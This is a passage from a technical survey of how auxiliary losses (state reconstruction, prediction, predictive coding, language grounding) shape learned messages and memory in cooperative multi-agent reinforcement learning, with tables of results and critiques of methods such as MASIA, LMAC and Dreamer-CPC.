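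These methods measure the error as ‖ŝ − s‖², where s is the true state and ŝ the reconstruction. The best reconstruction under this loss is the average of the states that are still possible. Suppose the goal lies at one of four points, (±1, ±1). Without a message, the receiver should predict (0, 0), and its squared error is 2. After the message "left", it should predict (−1, 0), with an error of 1. A message that gives the quadrant reduces the error to 0.

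This example also shows two weaknesses. The goal is never at (0, 0), and the receiver cannot tell from that prediction that it is only an average. The wall colour is also part of the global state, so the loss rewards reporting it too, in proportion to how much its numerical encoding varies rather than how much the colour matters for the task.

### MASIA: one summary of everyone's observations

*Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the receiver alone. In its method, MASIA, every agent broadcasts its raw observation at every step, and each agent passes all the observations through the same encoder.

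The encoder uses attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh many inputs against each other. It turns each observation into a query, a key and a value. A close match between one observation's query and another's key gives the second observation's value a large weight:

H = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V belong to the agents and d is the length of a key. A further network turns H into a summary z, with eight numbers per agent.

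Two auxiliary losses train the encoder. The first is the reconstruction error ‖g(z) − s‖², where g is a decoder. The second uses a transition model that predicts the summaries of the next two steps from the current summary and all the agents' actions. This loss is the squared distance between the predictions and the summaries the encoder later produces. Both losses have a weight of 1, and the reward gradient also reaches the encoder.

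Each agent needs only part of z. A focusing network, trained on reward, takes the agent's observation as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each entry of z. Multiplying z by these weights, entry by entry, shrinks the entries the agent does not need. The agent chooses its action from the result and its own observation. After training, the decoder and the transition model are no longer needed.

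The messages in MASIA are raw observations, so its losses can change how the receiver processes them but not what they contain. MASIA therefore tests whether receivers need help using information they already receive.

Guan and colleagues trained agents without messages in Traffic Junction and varied how far the agents could see. Agents that saw one cell around them learned better policies than both agents that saw only their own cell and agents that saw the whole map. An agent that sees the whole map can follow any policy that an agent that sees less can, so the extra information must have made learning harder.

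The extended version of the paper, *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compares methods that all learn from the same recorded episodes and never act in the environment during training, so differences in exploration cannot explain the results. In Hallway, agents start at random positions in separate corridors and see only their own position. All members of a group must reach the goal at the same time, and in the version below the two groups must arrive at different times. The table gives success rates in percent.

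| Task and quality of the recorded episodes | No messages | All observations shared, no encoder | MASIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway with two groups, poor | 0.0 | 40.8 | 73.4 |
| Hallway with two groups, medium | 0.0 | 38.6 | 81.9 |
| Traffic Junction, expert | 87.9 | 15.8 | 88.6 |
| Traffic Junction, expert with random errors | 78.1 | 48.2 | 72.7 |

In Hallway, agents need each other's positions, and MASIA's receivers made much better use of them than receivers that got the same observations without the encoder. In Traffic Junction, the messages brought no clear benefit. Sharing raw observations did great damage there, and MASIA mostly avoided the damage. (The Traffic Junction results vary widely, with reported spreads of 20 to 32 points, so the smaller differences in those rows mean little.)

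MASIA's encoder first trained on the auxiliary losses alone, which may explain part of its lead in this comparison. But the losses also helped when agents learned by acting. Without either of them, agents learned Hallway more slowly, and some of the five runs on the two-group version had not solved it after two million steps.

To show what the summary contains, Guan and colleagues projected summaries from a StarCraft task into two dimensions. Those from the search for the enemy, the battle and its aftermath formed separate regions. Like the clusters of autoencoded messages, these regions do not show which facts an agent acted on.

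### M2I2: rebuilding the state from incomplete messages

Broadcasting every observation may require too much communication. Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *M2I2*, object that MASIA assumes agents have access to everything their teammates see. In their method, an importance network gives each entry in a sender's observation a weight. The sender multiplies the highest-weighted entries by their weights and sets the others to zero. In the main experiments, it sends 60% of the entries.

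The receiver uses attention to combine the messages into a representation z, and a decoder rebuilds the global state from z. This resembles masked modelling, a common way to train language and image models, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. Here the hidden parts are what the agents did not see or send.

A second auxiliary loss trains an inverse model to work out which actions the team took between two consecutive representations. The total loss is

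reinforcement-learning loss + β (‖ŝ − s‖² + ‖â − a‖²),

where a stands for the actions of all the agents, â for the inverse model's prediction and β is 1. The importance network learns differently. The other networks take a trial step down the gradient of this loss, and the importance network then changes its weights so that the loss after such a step would be lower. Unlike in MASIA, the reconstruction loss therefore affects what senders send.

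Sun and colleagues say that the inverse model lets agents infer their teammates' intentions, but the loss only requires the model to identify an action that has already happened, using the representations from before and after it. When an agent has to act, it has only the earlier representation. The loss favours facts that the team's actions change, such as the agents' positions, over fixed background like the wall colour. But the goal in the room with four quadrants is also fixed, so if an agent's movement already reveals its action, only the reconstruction loss and the reward favour including the goal.

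Sun and colleagues report that M2I2 did better than MASIA and three other communication methods in Hallway, a predator-prey game and several StarCraft tasks, with five random seeds each. They also score "communication efficiency", which is the gain over a version without messages divided by the share of communication used. In Hallway, M2I2 scores 165.6% and MASIA 98.6%. Since M2I2 sends about 60% and MASIA everything, the gains themselves are 99.4 and 98.6 percentage points, which is practically a tie. In the StarCraft tasks M2I2 has a real lead. Its gain was about 59 points compared with 47 for MASIA in the standard tasks, and 36 compared with 29 in tasks chosen to emphasise communication. (The 60% also leaves out a cost. The selection changes from step to step, so a real channel would have to carry which entries each message contains.)

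Sending 60% of the entries worked better than sending 40% or 80%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the larger messages included redundant and misleading information, while the smaller ones left out something critical. Replacing the importance network with random selection also lowered the win rate. But this comparison does not isolate the value of choosing entries well, because the random version dropped whole observations at some steps, while the full method dropped entries within each observation.

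### LMAC: a language model writes the protocol

In MASIA and M2I2, agents learn by gradient descent how to select or combine the contents of observations. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model design the messages. Its method, LMAC, gives the model (GPT-4.1 in most experiments) a description of the task and of what each number in the state and the observations means. The model then writes a Python function that takes the agents' observations and returns each receiver's message. The function has no trainable parts, and the language model is not used once the agents start training.

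Anyone who reads the code can see what a message contains, so it is largely clear before training whether a team's messages will contain information and whether it will be the intended information. It is still an open question whether that information is the right information and whether receivers use it.

#### Measuring what each agent can recover

To test a protocol, Bae and colleagues use 5,000 recorded episodes per task. They train a decoder to reconstruct the global state from one agent's history and the messages it would have received. They then compare its reconstructions with the messages and with zeros in their place. For agent i, entry d of the state and time t, the state-awareness indicator is

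χ = 1 if (ŝ − s)² ≤ α, and 0 otherwise.

The indicator turns a long list of errors into a simple statement that the language model can use as feedback, such as "Baneling 3 can recover the Roach's horizontal position in 60% of steps".

The language model receives two rounds of feedback. The first shows how often each agent recovers each entry of the state. The model identifies the entries that agents fail to recover, suggests what information is missing and rewrites the code. The second round shows how much recovery varies between agents, and the model adds what the less informed agents need. The order matters because the variance is also zero when no agent can recover an entry. The final message contains the output of all three versions of the function.

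The threshold α is looser than it may appear because it applies to the squared error. For most of the StarCraft tasks α is 0.05, so a coordinate counts as recovered if the estimate is within 0.22 of the true value, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 across the map. If a unit were equally likely to be anywhere, an agent that always guessed the middle would be counted as recovering the unit's horizontal position 45% of the time.

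#### The Overseer and the Banelings

In one of the tasks, one Overseer (a flying scout) and ten Banelings must kill a single enemy, a Roach, on a map full of cliffs. Banelings destroy themselves when they attack. The Overseer and the Roach start close together at a random place. The Banelings start elsewhere, cannot see the Roach, and need to reach it at about the same time as each other.

| Version | What the protocol adds | Problem that the feedback identifies |
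|---|---|---|
| First | The Roach's position relative to the Overseer | Banelings have difficulty inferring where the Overseer is |
| Second | The Overseer's relative position and recent history | Some Banelings cannot tell which teammates they are seeing |
| Third | A fixed reference point centred on the Overseer, and the identities of the agents it observes | – |

In a sample of the first version's code, the Overseer sends 14 numbers and the Banelings send nothing. The 14 numbers are the Roach's horizontal and vertical offsets, a flag for whether the Roach is visible, and 11 numbers that identify the sender.

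Suppose the Roach is at (0.70, 0.40) and the Overseer at (0.66, 0.45). The message gives the Roach's offset from the Overseer, (0.04, −0.05). A Baneling at (0.20, 0.30) has to travel (0.50, 0.10) to reach the Roach, but it can't work this out from the message, which would be the same if the Overseer and the Roach were both in the opposite corner. If the Baneling also learns that the Overseer's offset from its own position is (0.46, 0.15), it can add the two offsets to get the answer. The message is therefore true and relevant, but a receiver can't use it without also knowing where the Overseer is.

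In the sample feedback for this map, the three Banelings shown recovered the Overseer's horizontal position in 56% to 65% of steps with the first protocol, compared with 39% to 52% without messages. The figures without messages are close to the 45% that guessing the middle would achieve.

But the same Banelings recovered the Overseer's vertical position in 97% or 98% of steps, compared with 37% to 39% without messages, even though the message does not include it. The decoder had presumably learned some regularity of the map, such as a link between the offset and where the units start. A high recovery rate therefore shows that a trained decoder can infer a fact from the message in these episodes, but the message may not contain that fact. The inference might fail on a map with different starting places.

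#### Training the receivers

The agents do not act on the code's output directly. During reinforcement learning, an encoder turns an agent's history and incoming message into a vector z, which goes into the network that estimates the value of each action. Three auxiliary terms shape z:

- A decoder rebuilds the global state from z, with the usual squared error.
- The decoder also predicts the state-awareness indicator for every entry of the state, which tells the agent how far it can rely on each estimate. This term has a weight of 0.1.
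- A consistency loss, ‖z′ − z‖², compares z with a vector z′ that a second encoder produces from the decoder's output. Anything in z that does not survive this round trip raises the loss.

The reliability prediction helps separate informed estimates from averages over possible locations. A receiver with no information about the goal's location may produce the same estimate as one with information that the goal is in the middle, but the first should predict lower reliability.

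The consistency loss removes whatever z contains beyond the estimated state and its reliability. This removes redundant detail, but it could also remove useful information that is not part of the state, such as a teammate's plan. The method thus relies heavily on the assumption that a good estimate of the state is what a receiver needs.

Bae and colleagues tested each part on four StarCraft tasks that depend heavily on communication. The table gives the average win rate and its standard deviation over five seeds.

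| Version of LMAC | Win rate |
|---|---|
| First protocol only | 68.5% ± 3.8 |
| After the first round of feedback | 77.8% ± 2.2 |
| After both rounds (full method) | 82.9% ± 1.9 |
| Full protocol without the reliability signal | 76.6% ± 5.6 |
| Full protocol without the consistency loss | 66.5% ± 2.1 |

Both rounds of feedback helped, but the full protocol without the consistency loss did slightly worse than the first protocol with it. How the receivers processed messages therefore mattered about as much as improving the messages. The evidence for the reliability signal is weaker. Removing it led to a drop of 6.3 points, but results without it varied so much between seeds that the drop was just short of significance at the 5% level.

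Another experiment kept LMAC's receivers but replaced the messages. In the Overseer task, teams won 96.2% of games with the language model's protocol and 59.0% with messages from SMS, an earlier method that selects messages by their estimated value to the receiver. SMS by itself won 56.1%. In another task, the corresponding win rates were 75.2%, 23.5% and 21.5%. LMAC's training procedure improved SMS's results only slightly, so it cannot explain LMAC's lead over SMS.

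Feeding all the raw observations into the same receivers would have been a useful test. If the receivers did as well as with the written protocol, the language model's selection would matter less than the losses. MASIA comes close to this test, but it uses a different encoder and lacks the reliability and consistency terms.

The method also needs meaningful labels for the numbers in an observation, though it worked almost as well when Bae and colleagues described the observations only in blocks, such as "enemy observation" or "last action". Camera images would first require a system that extracts objects and their positions.

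### When the true state is worth little

LMAC's results are harder to interpret on SMACv2, a set of StarCraft battles with randomised units and starting positions. Bae and colleagues built LMAC on QMIX, a standard algorithm that trains agents jointly but gives them no messages. They compared LMAC with MASIA, plain QMIX, a version of QMIX that shares all observations, and another that gives every agent the true global state, even when acting. The table shows percentage win rates after three million steps in five-against-five battles, with standard deviations over five seeds. Terran, Protoss and Zerg are the three StarCraft factions.

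| What agents receive | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 61.69 ± 5.4 | 48.44 ± 4.3 | 34.79 ± 4.7 |
| All observations | 18.44 ± 1.7 | 16.93 ± 3.1 | 6.83 ± 1.8 |
| MASIA's summary | 54.72 ± 7.0 | 32.43 ± 3.7 | 34.22 ± 2.6 |
| True state | 64.77 ± 2.8 | 56.40 ± 2.3 | 40.06 ± 3.4 |
| LMAC's messages | 67.87 ± 2.8 | 57.96 ± 4.0 | 42.18 ± 4.4 |

In the Terran battles, supplying the true state raised the win rate by only 3.1 points, well within the variation between seeds. Either the agents already saw most of what they needed, or they could not learn to use the rest. In both cases, a loss that makes messages reveal the state could help little in these battles. Supplying the state helped more in the Protoss battles, where it raised the win rate by 8.0 points.

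Sharing all observations cut the Terran win rate by 43 points. The agents could have played as well as before by ignoring the extra numbers, so the drop came from a difficulty in learning rather than a lack of information. A Terran agent's own observation has 82 numbers, and adding those of its four teammates brings the total to 410. Each observation also gives positions relative to the agent that made it, so the same enemy appears at a different position in each. The true state has only 120 numbers and a single set of coordinates, which may be why it did not cause a similar drop.

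MASIA's encoder prevented most of this damage in two of the three settings, as it had in Traffic Junction. But teams using MASIA did not beat teams without messages in any of the three, and in the Protoss battles they did 16 points worse. This is consistent with MASIA's success in Hallway, because an agent there cannot time its arrival without knowing where the others are.

Bae and colleagues describe the version with the true state as an upper bound, yet LMAC's average is higher in all three settings. Messages built from observations cannot contain more information about the current state than the state itself, so if the lead is real, it must come from easier learning. LMAC gives its receivers a compact vector shaped by auxiliary losses, while the agents with the true state get the raw numbers. In the Terran battles, however, LMAC's lead of 3.1 points over those agents is not statistically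 significant, and its lead of 6.2 points over agents without messages falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

Better knowledge of the state therefore probably does not explain most of LMAC's gain in the Terran battles. The auxiliary losses may instead have improved how each agent represents its own history. Training LMAC's receivers with the same losses but empty messages would have tested this, but Bae and colleagues report no such run.

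The comparison also favours LMAC in two ways. First, Bae and colleagues ran the other methods themselves, using the original code and default settings, which may not suit these battles. One of them, COLA, won 0.01% of the Protoss games, although plain QMIX won 48%. Second, they report LMAC's results with the best-performing threshold α. On the communication-heavy tasks, the average win rate ranged from 77.2% to 82.9% depending on the threshold. This 5.7-point range is wider than LMAC's 4.1-point lead over the best competing communication method in the Terran battles. It is far too small to explain the damage from sharing every observation, although better-tuned settings might have reduced that damage.

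## Memory for messages when no single moment reveals the state

Rebuilding the global state from messages sent at one step works only if the agents' combined observations at that step reveal it. Often they don't, for example when an agent saw the goal ten steps ago and has since turned away. Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents can act on the latest messages alone if their pooled observations always reveal the state and the channel is wide enough to share them. Otherwise they generally need memory, for instance when a report takes several symbols or the channel allows only a few messages per episode.

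Real channels delay and lose messages. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, study messages that leave at step t and arrive at step t + d. They score a late message by how much it improves the receiver's prospects compared with no message, minus a penalty for how far it shifts the receiver's action probabilities from those an up-to-date message would produce. For example, an old report about a moving prey can be both useful and misleading. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) covers the case where messages also go missing, and frames the problem as estimating the current state from the old messages the receiver has.

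### Keeping a fact until it is needed

A receiver with recurrent memory updates it at every step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, mₜ₋₁).

The new memory hₜ depends on the old memory, the current observation oₜ and the messages mₜ₋₁ that teammates sent one step earlier. The policy then uses hₜ to pick an action. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent also computes its outgoing message from this memory, so it can report things it no longer sees.

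Suppose the room with four quadrants lies at the end of a corridor, and the sender glimpses the goal only once.

| Step | Sender sees | Receiver gets | Receiver's memory must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal at top right | Nothing | – |
| 2 | A wall | "Top right" | Store the quadrant |
| 3–7 | A wall | Nothing new | Keep it |
| 8 | A wall | Nothing new | Supply it for the choice of quadrant |

At step 8, neither the agents' observations nor any new message contains the goal's location, so the choice depends on whether memory has preserved it through six updates. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of memory, each update sets each entry to a weighted average of its old value and a new candidate, with a learned gate as the weight on the candidate. If the gate stays at 0.1, 53% of the stored value survives six updates but only 0.5% survives fifty. If it stays at 0.01, 61% survives fifty.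 The network has to learn to keep the gate close to zero, and the reward that could train it to do this arrives only after the choice.

An auxiliary loss can help either the sender or the receiver. A loss on the message, such as autoencoding, trains the sender to include the goal at step 1 but does not stop the receiver from forgetting it at step 4. A loss on the receiver's memory, such as predicting the goal from hₜ at every step, trains the receiver to remember what was reported. This second loss cannot recover a fact that nobody sent, but it can change what senders report if its gradient reaches them.

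An agent can store earlier messages in its position instead of in its network. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent without recurrent memory that moves along a line and must reach position 11, 12, 13 or 14. It receives the target as two symbols, each A or B, one per step. It moves to position 4 after a first A and to 5 after a first B, so its position records the symbol. The second symbol takes it to 7, 8, 9 or 10, and four more steps bring it to the right target. So even if removing a receiver's recurrent network does not lower reward, the receiver may still be using earlier messages.

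Agents can also cope with gaps by predicting the missing messages. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a recurrent module to StarCraft agents already trained with perfect communication. When 90% of messages are lost at random, an interruption lasts ten steps on average, too long for the last message received to remain a good substitute. The module's predictions preserved 92.1% of the original win rate. Either the module could predict most of the messages' content from earlier ones, or the battles did not depend much on communication.

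### Messages as a shared description of the state

Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a message loss from a model of the whole team. Their method, MARL-CPC, uses collective predictive coding, a theory of how symbols emerge in groups. It treats the agents' joint message m as a hidden variable that explains all their observations x:

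P(x, m) = P(m) ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | m).

From this model they derive an objective that each agent i can maximise separately:

Jᵢ = E[log P(xᵢ | m)] − KL(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ)).

The first term measures how well the agent can reconstruct its own observation from everyone's messages. The second penalises the agent's message probabilities Q for differing from a fixed distribution P, which in the experiments makes all symbols equally likely. The sum of these objectives is a lower bound on the log probability of all the observations, so Yoshida and Taniguchi interpret the joint message as an estimate of the global state. The reward gradient trains the policy but not the messages. Lin and colleagues' autoencoder is the special case in which the decoder receives only the agent's own message and there is no second term.

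The state-estimate interpretation needs two qualifications. First, each agent treats its teammates' messages as fixed inputs and ignores how its own message affects their reconstructions. The loss therefore trains each agent to describe what it observes, whether or not a teammate needs that information.

Second, the two terms can cancel. Suppose the sender sees "left" or "right" equally often and has two symbols. A perfect code improves reconstruction by 1 bit but worsens the second term by 1 bit, so with an ideal decoder it scores no better than babbling. The agents did learn to communicate, so something in training must have favored it. The reason may have been a decoder that predicts each number in the observation separately. With the two observations written as (1, 0) and (0, 1), such a decoder would lose 2 bits without a message instead of 1.

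The first experiment is essentially that example with five symbols. One of two agents sees the correct side, and each earns 1 for choosing it and loses 0.1 otherwise. Rewards are separate, so the informed agent gains nothing by sharing. The pair can average 1.45 without communication and 2 with it. Agents trained with MARL-CPC came close to 2, while agents that learned messages as actions did no better than agents without a channel. In a cooperative version, where both had to be right to earn the reward, learning messages as actions also worked, but those agents learned more slowly and ended at a lower reward than agents trained with MARL-CPC.

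In the second task, Observer, the sender sees which cell of a 4×4 grid hides a reward, but it cannot move and earns nothing. The receiver sees only its own position and has to dig in the right cell. Over ten runs, teams using MARL-CPC again clearly outperformed both agents without messages and agents that learned messages as actions.

To check that the receivers used the messages, Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced trained teams' messages with random symbols or zeros over 100 trials. Performance dropped significantly in both conditions. The random condition is more convincing, given Lowe and colleagues' warning about zeroed messages. But a random symbol can send the receiver to the wrong cell, which may be worse than no information, so the drop may overstate how much the messages helped. The comparison with agents trained without a channel does not have this problem.

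In Observer, the sender sees only the fact that the receiver needs, so there is little doubt about what its messages mean. The task therefore cannot test whether MARL-CPC would favour the goal over the colour of a wall if the sender saw both.

### Adding a world model

A MARL-CPC message depends only on what the sender sees at that moment. Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2026), in *Dreamer-CPC*, compute messages from memory instead. Each agent has its own copy of DreamerV3, a single-agent method that learns a recurrent model of the environment and trains the policy on episodes imagined by that model. The main updates are

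hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, m̂ₜ),
zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ),
mₜ ~ q(m | ξₜ, hₜ, zₜ).

Here hₜ is the memory, aₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action, and zₜ is a latent that adds information from the current observation xₜ. A second memory, ξₜ, summarises earlier messages. Each agent uses ξₜ to predict its current message before taking the new observation into account, and m̂ₜ collects all the agents' predictions. A newly observed fact therefore enters a teammate's memory one step later.

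A single loss trains the memory and the messages. It trains each agent to predict its observation, its reward and whether the episode continues, and it penalises latents and messages that are hard to predict from the past. No gradients pass between agents. The penalties on messages have weights of only 0.001 and 0.0001, so they are unlikely to cancel the benefit of an informative code as they could in MARL-CPC. However, the decoder receives hₜ and zₜ along with the messages and could reconstruct the observation from hₜ and zₜ alone, so this loss encourages informative messages less directly than one whose decoder receives only messages.

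Takayama and colleagues tested the method on Observer, where the two agents' pooled observations reveal the state at every step, and on a new task, CatchApple. In CatchApple, an object falls through an 8×8 grid, straight down or diagonally, and bounces off the sides. The sender watches the object but loses sight of it in a hidden region. The receiver moves a catcher along the ground and does not see the object's column until it is too late to react. At some steps, even the pooled observations do not reveal where the object is. Predicting where it will land also takes more than one observation, because a single position does not reveal its direction.

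In both tasks, only the receiver gets a reward, which is 1 for each success and −0.01 for every other step. The table shows its total reward per episode, averaged over the middle half of ten runs.

| Agents | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| World model, shared observations | 53.63 | 38.21 |
| Dreamer-CPC, four symbols from five | 39.85 | 28.53 |
| Dreamer-CPC, one symbol from twenty | 19.72 | 20.47 |
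| MARL-CPC, four symbols from five | 6.81 | 5.52 |
| MARL-CPC, one symbol from twenty | 7.31 | 4.98 |
| World model, no messages | 0.48 | 5.93 |
| No world model, no messages | 1.74 | 4.66 |

In CatchApple, the better version of Dreamer-CPC caught about 33 objects per episode, compared with 11 for the same world model without messages and 43 with shared observations. The world model alone did not help in Observer and helped little in CatchApple, so the messages must have been essential. The sender had no reward to learn from, so the auxiliary loss alone made its messages useful.

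Whether memory explains Dreamer-CPC's lead over MARL-CPC is less clear. If it did, the lead should be much larger in CatchApple than in Observer, where the current observations are enough. But Dreamer-CPC's best score was about five times MARL-CPC's in both tasks. The two methods also train their policies differently, and DreamerV3 may be better at learning to use messages. Testing a version of Dreamer-CPC whose messages depended only on the current observation would separate the two explanations. One result does suggest that memory matters, since MARL-CPC scored clearly above the agents without messages in Observer but about the same as them in CatchApple.

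The message format also made a large difference. One symbol from a vocabulary of 20 is enough to name any of the 16 cells in Observer, yet teams that sent one such symbol earned only half as much reward as teams that sent four symbols from a smaller vocabulary. The difficulty was therefore in learning or using a code, not in the channel's capacity. Takayama and colleagues state that they did not analyse what the messages contained, so it is unknown whether the CatchApple sender reported the object's position, its direction or a predicted landing column.

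### Training memory to predict teammates

Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, put the loss directly on memory. In their method, BEPAL, each agent updates a recurrent hidden state from its observation and an attention-weighted sum of incoming messages. From that hidden state, a decoder predicts every agent's motion and future reward. The auxiliary loss is

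μ ‖b̄ − b‖² + ν ‖p̄ − p‖²,

where b and p are the predicted motion and rewards, b̄ and p̄ are the true values, and μ and ν are weights. The true values come from the other agents, so training is centralised. An agent's message is the hidden state itself, which the agent can choose to send or withhold. One loss therefore shapes both what agents remember and what they send.

The ablation covered two tasks. In a football task, three attackers with limited vision face a defender and a goalkeeper. In the other, agents search for a stationary prey on a 12×12 grid with obstacles. Results are averages over five seeds.

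| Version | Football: attacks that scored | Prey search: steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.64% | 22.21 |
| Without reward prediction | 72.97% | 24.52 |
| Without motion prediction | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Without either | 8.35% | 39.37 |

The search ends after 40 steps, so agents without the auxiliary loss almost always failed. Predicting motion accounted for most of the improvement, but the accuracy of reward prediction correlated more strongly with performance (0.55, compared with 0.41 for motion). Huang and colleagues explain that reward prediction overlaps with what the critic already learns, so its accuracy reflects how well training is going, but training agents to predict reward adds little. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether training agents to make that prediction helps.

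In one recorded game, the decoder's output showed news of the prey's location passing from one agent to another. At step 11, before any agent had found the prey, the decoder's prediction from one agent's hidden state put the prey in an area nobody had searched. At step 20, a teammate saw the prey and broadcast its own hidden state, while the others were still heading elsewhere. At step 21, the prediction for the first agent moved to the prey's true location, and the whole team turned towards it.

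This is the pattern expected from working communication, but the evidence comes from a single game and includes no intervention. Part of the gain may also come from a better observation encoder, as with Lin and colleagues' reconstruction loss, and the ablation does not include a silent channel.

Pina and colleagues use prediction to train the messages instead. In their method, MARC, a separate recurrent network predicts the next observation from past observations and messages, and they add its squared error to the reinforcement-learning loss. The agents do not use this network as their memory when choosing actions.

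Their justification is that adding past messages m⁻ to past observations o⁻ cannot increase uncertainty about the next observation o:

H(o | o⁻) ≥ H(o | o⁻, m⁻).

The inequality holds for any messages, including random ones, for which the two sides are equal. It is therefore consistent with messages helping, but is no reason to expect that they will. If an agent's message depends only on its own past observations, the message gives that agent no new information about its future, so any gain has to come from teammates' messages.

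MARC did well in several StarCraft battles, and it was one of only two methods that learned a predator-prey game with heavy penalties for attacking alone. The evidence that the prediction loss was responsible is weak, because Pina and colleagues' ablation compares the messages from one winning episode with the loss and one without it, but not the win rates. With the loss, the numbers in the messages ranged from about −4 to 4 instead of −10 to 10, and their entropy fell from 2.065 to 1.279 for one agent. The change of scale is enough to explain this drop in entropy, which Pina and colleagues interpret as less ambiguity. Dividing every number by 2.5 would shrink the range by the same amount and lower the entropy by 0.92 nats without changing what the messages convey.

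### Turning a receiver's belief into a picture

Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, gave the receiver a memory that changes only when a message arrives, so the content of one message cannot fade before the next as it can in a GRU. The loss trains the memory to predict what the receiver will see during the rest of the episode. An image decoder can then turn the memory into a picture of what the receiver expects.

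Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky wanted messages to work like extra observations instead of commands. A receiver that hears about a flag should act as if it had seen the flag. In their test, a path forks and the flag lies at the end of one branch. The sender sees the whole map, while the receiver sees one pixel in each direction and has time to explore only one branch, so guessing succeeds half the time. Receivers with the new memory succeeded more often, although performance fell sharply when the flag was further away. A baseline with an ordinary recurrent network never did better than guessing, which they attribute to its additional parameters.

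The decoded pictures showed parts of the corridor that led to the flag. They are unusually direct evidence of what a receiver's memory contains, but they do not show whether the message was a description or a command. The belief is a prediction of the receiver's own future observations, which depend on where it goes, so a receiver that took a symbol to mean "go left" would also expect to see the left corridor. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky acknowledge that their task does not require the distinction. One could test it by forcing the receiver into the right corridor and checking whether its belief still places the flag on the left.

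The method also assumes that the sender is reliable and that objects stay where they are. If the flag moved after the sender reported it, the receiver would keep the old location until another message arrived. Justus (2026), in *Grounded Communication Policies in Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a recurrent memory of common ground that agents would revise and repair through several rounds of messages. This is a doctoral plan and has no results so far.

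### When predicting the state adds something

An agent can sometimes learn to remember the state from reward alone, without an auxiliary loss. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) examines when this happens, using a single agent and tasks whose hidden state is known exactly. In one family of tasks, binary digits appear one at a time, and the agent chooses about half of them while the rest are random. It earns a reward at the end if the whole number is divisible by k. The agent sees every digit, so it only has to remember the remainder of the number so far when divided by k, which has k possible values. A GRU trained directly to report this remainder did so perfectly, so the network has enough capacity to track it.

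Allchin then compared agents trained on reward alone with agents also trained with a loss for predicting the true remainder. Rewards are fractions of the best achievable reward, averaged over five seeds.

| k | Reward without the loss | Change with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

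For k = 2 and 3, agents trained on reward alone already carried most of the information about the remainder that a probe could read from agents trained with the loss, so the loss had little to add. The loss helped most for k = 11, where the basic learner failed and the probe's gain over guessing was only about a third of its gain with the loss.

BEPAL fits this pattern, since its agents almost always failed without the auxiliary loss. But a large gain from adding the loss to a failing baseline may shrink if a better reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn the task without it. In Allchin's experiments, replacing a weak algorithm with a stronger one raised both the reward and the probe's accuracy.

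The prediction target also matters. Predicting the current digit, which can depend on the remainder only through the agent's own choices, added nothing for k = 3. For k = 5, Allchin gave the agent an extra symbol that revealed the remainder 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. This alone raised the reward to 0.90, and training the agent to predict the symbol raised it to 0.93. The prediction loss helped more on sequences longer than those in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. By analogy, a more informative message may help a receiver more than an extra loss on its memory. However, Allchin's agent had observed everything it needed, whereas a receiver depends on what its teammates choose to send.

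An agent may make poor decisions even when its memory contains the state. In another of Allchin's tasks, the sequence had to end in 1000. A probe could read the state from the agent's memory far more accurately than chance, but the agent earned only 41% of the achievable reward. Likewise, a receiver may be unable to use the goal's location even if a probe can find it in the receiver's memory.

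## Messages tied to human language

In most of these experiments, people need a probe to read the messages. Two designs tie messages to sentences so that people or unfamiliar agents might understand them directly. One pulls real-valued messages towards sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes so that similar sentences get similar vectors. The other trains agents to read and write a small language.

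### Vectors that resemble sentences

*Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. In its method, LangGround, GPT-4 agents first play the task through a text interface, choosing actions and writing messages to each other. Li and colleagues store each message with its sender's observation and action, which gives 1,893 to 2,550 examples per task. An embedding model then turns every sentence into 256 numbers.

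The reinforcement-learning agents also send 256 numbers. At each step, the method looks up the sender's observation and action in the dataset. If they are there, it adds the loss

1 − cos(m, e),

where m is the message, e is the embedding of the stored sentence and cos is their cosine similarity. Situations missing from the dataset provide no language signal. The reward gradient also trains the messages, and an agent's messages and actions both depend on the same recurrent memory.

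Li and colleagues write that the loss also guides the agents' actions by rewarding imitation of GPT-4. But the formula takes the agent's action as given and adjusts only the message, so any benefit to the actions has to come through the shared memory.

LangGround was tested on two tasks with three random seeds. In this version of Predator-Prey, three agents have 20 steps to gather at a stationary prey on a 5×5 grid. They see either one cell around them or only their own cell. In a search-and-rescue task, three agents move between five rooms and defuse bombs by cutting coloured wires in the right order, but each agent has cutters for only two of the three colours. LangGround did about as well as autoencoded messages in Predator-Prey. In search and rescue, it needed fewer steps than all the other methods.

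### Learning to write and read

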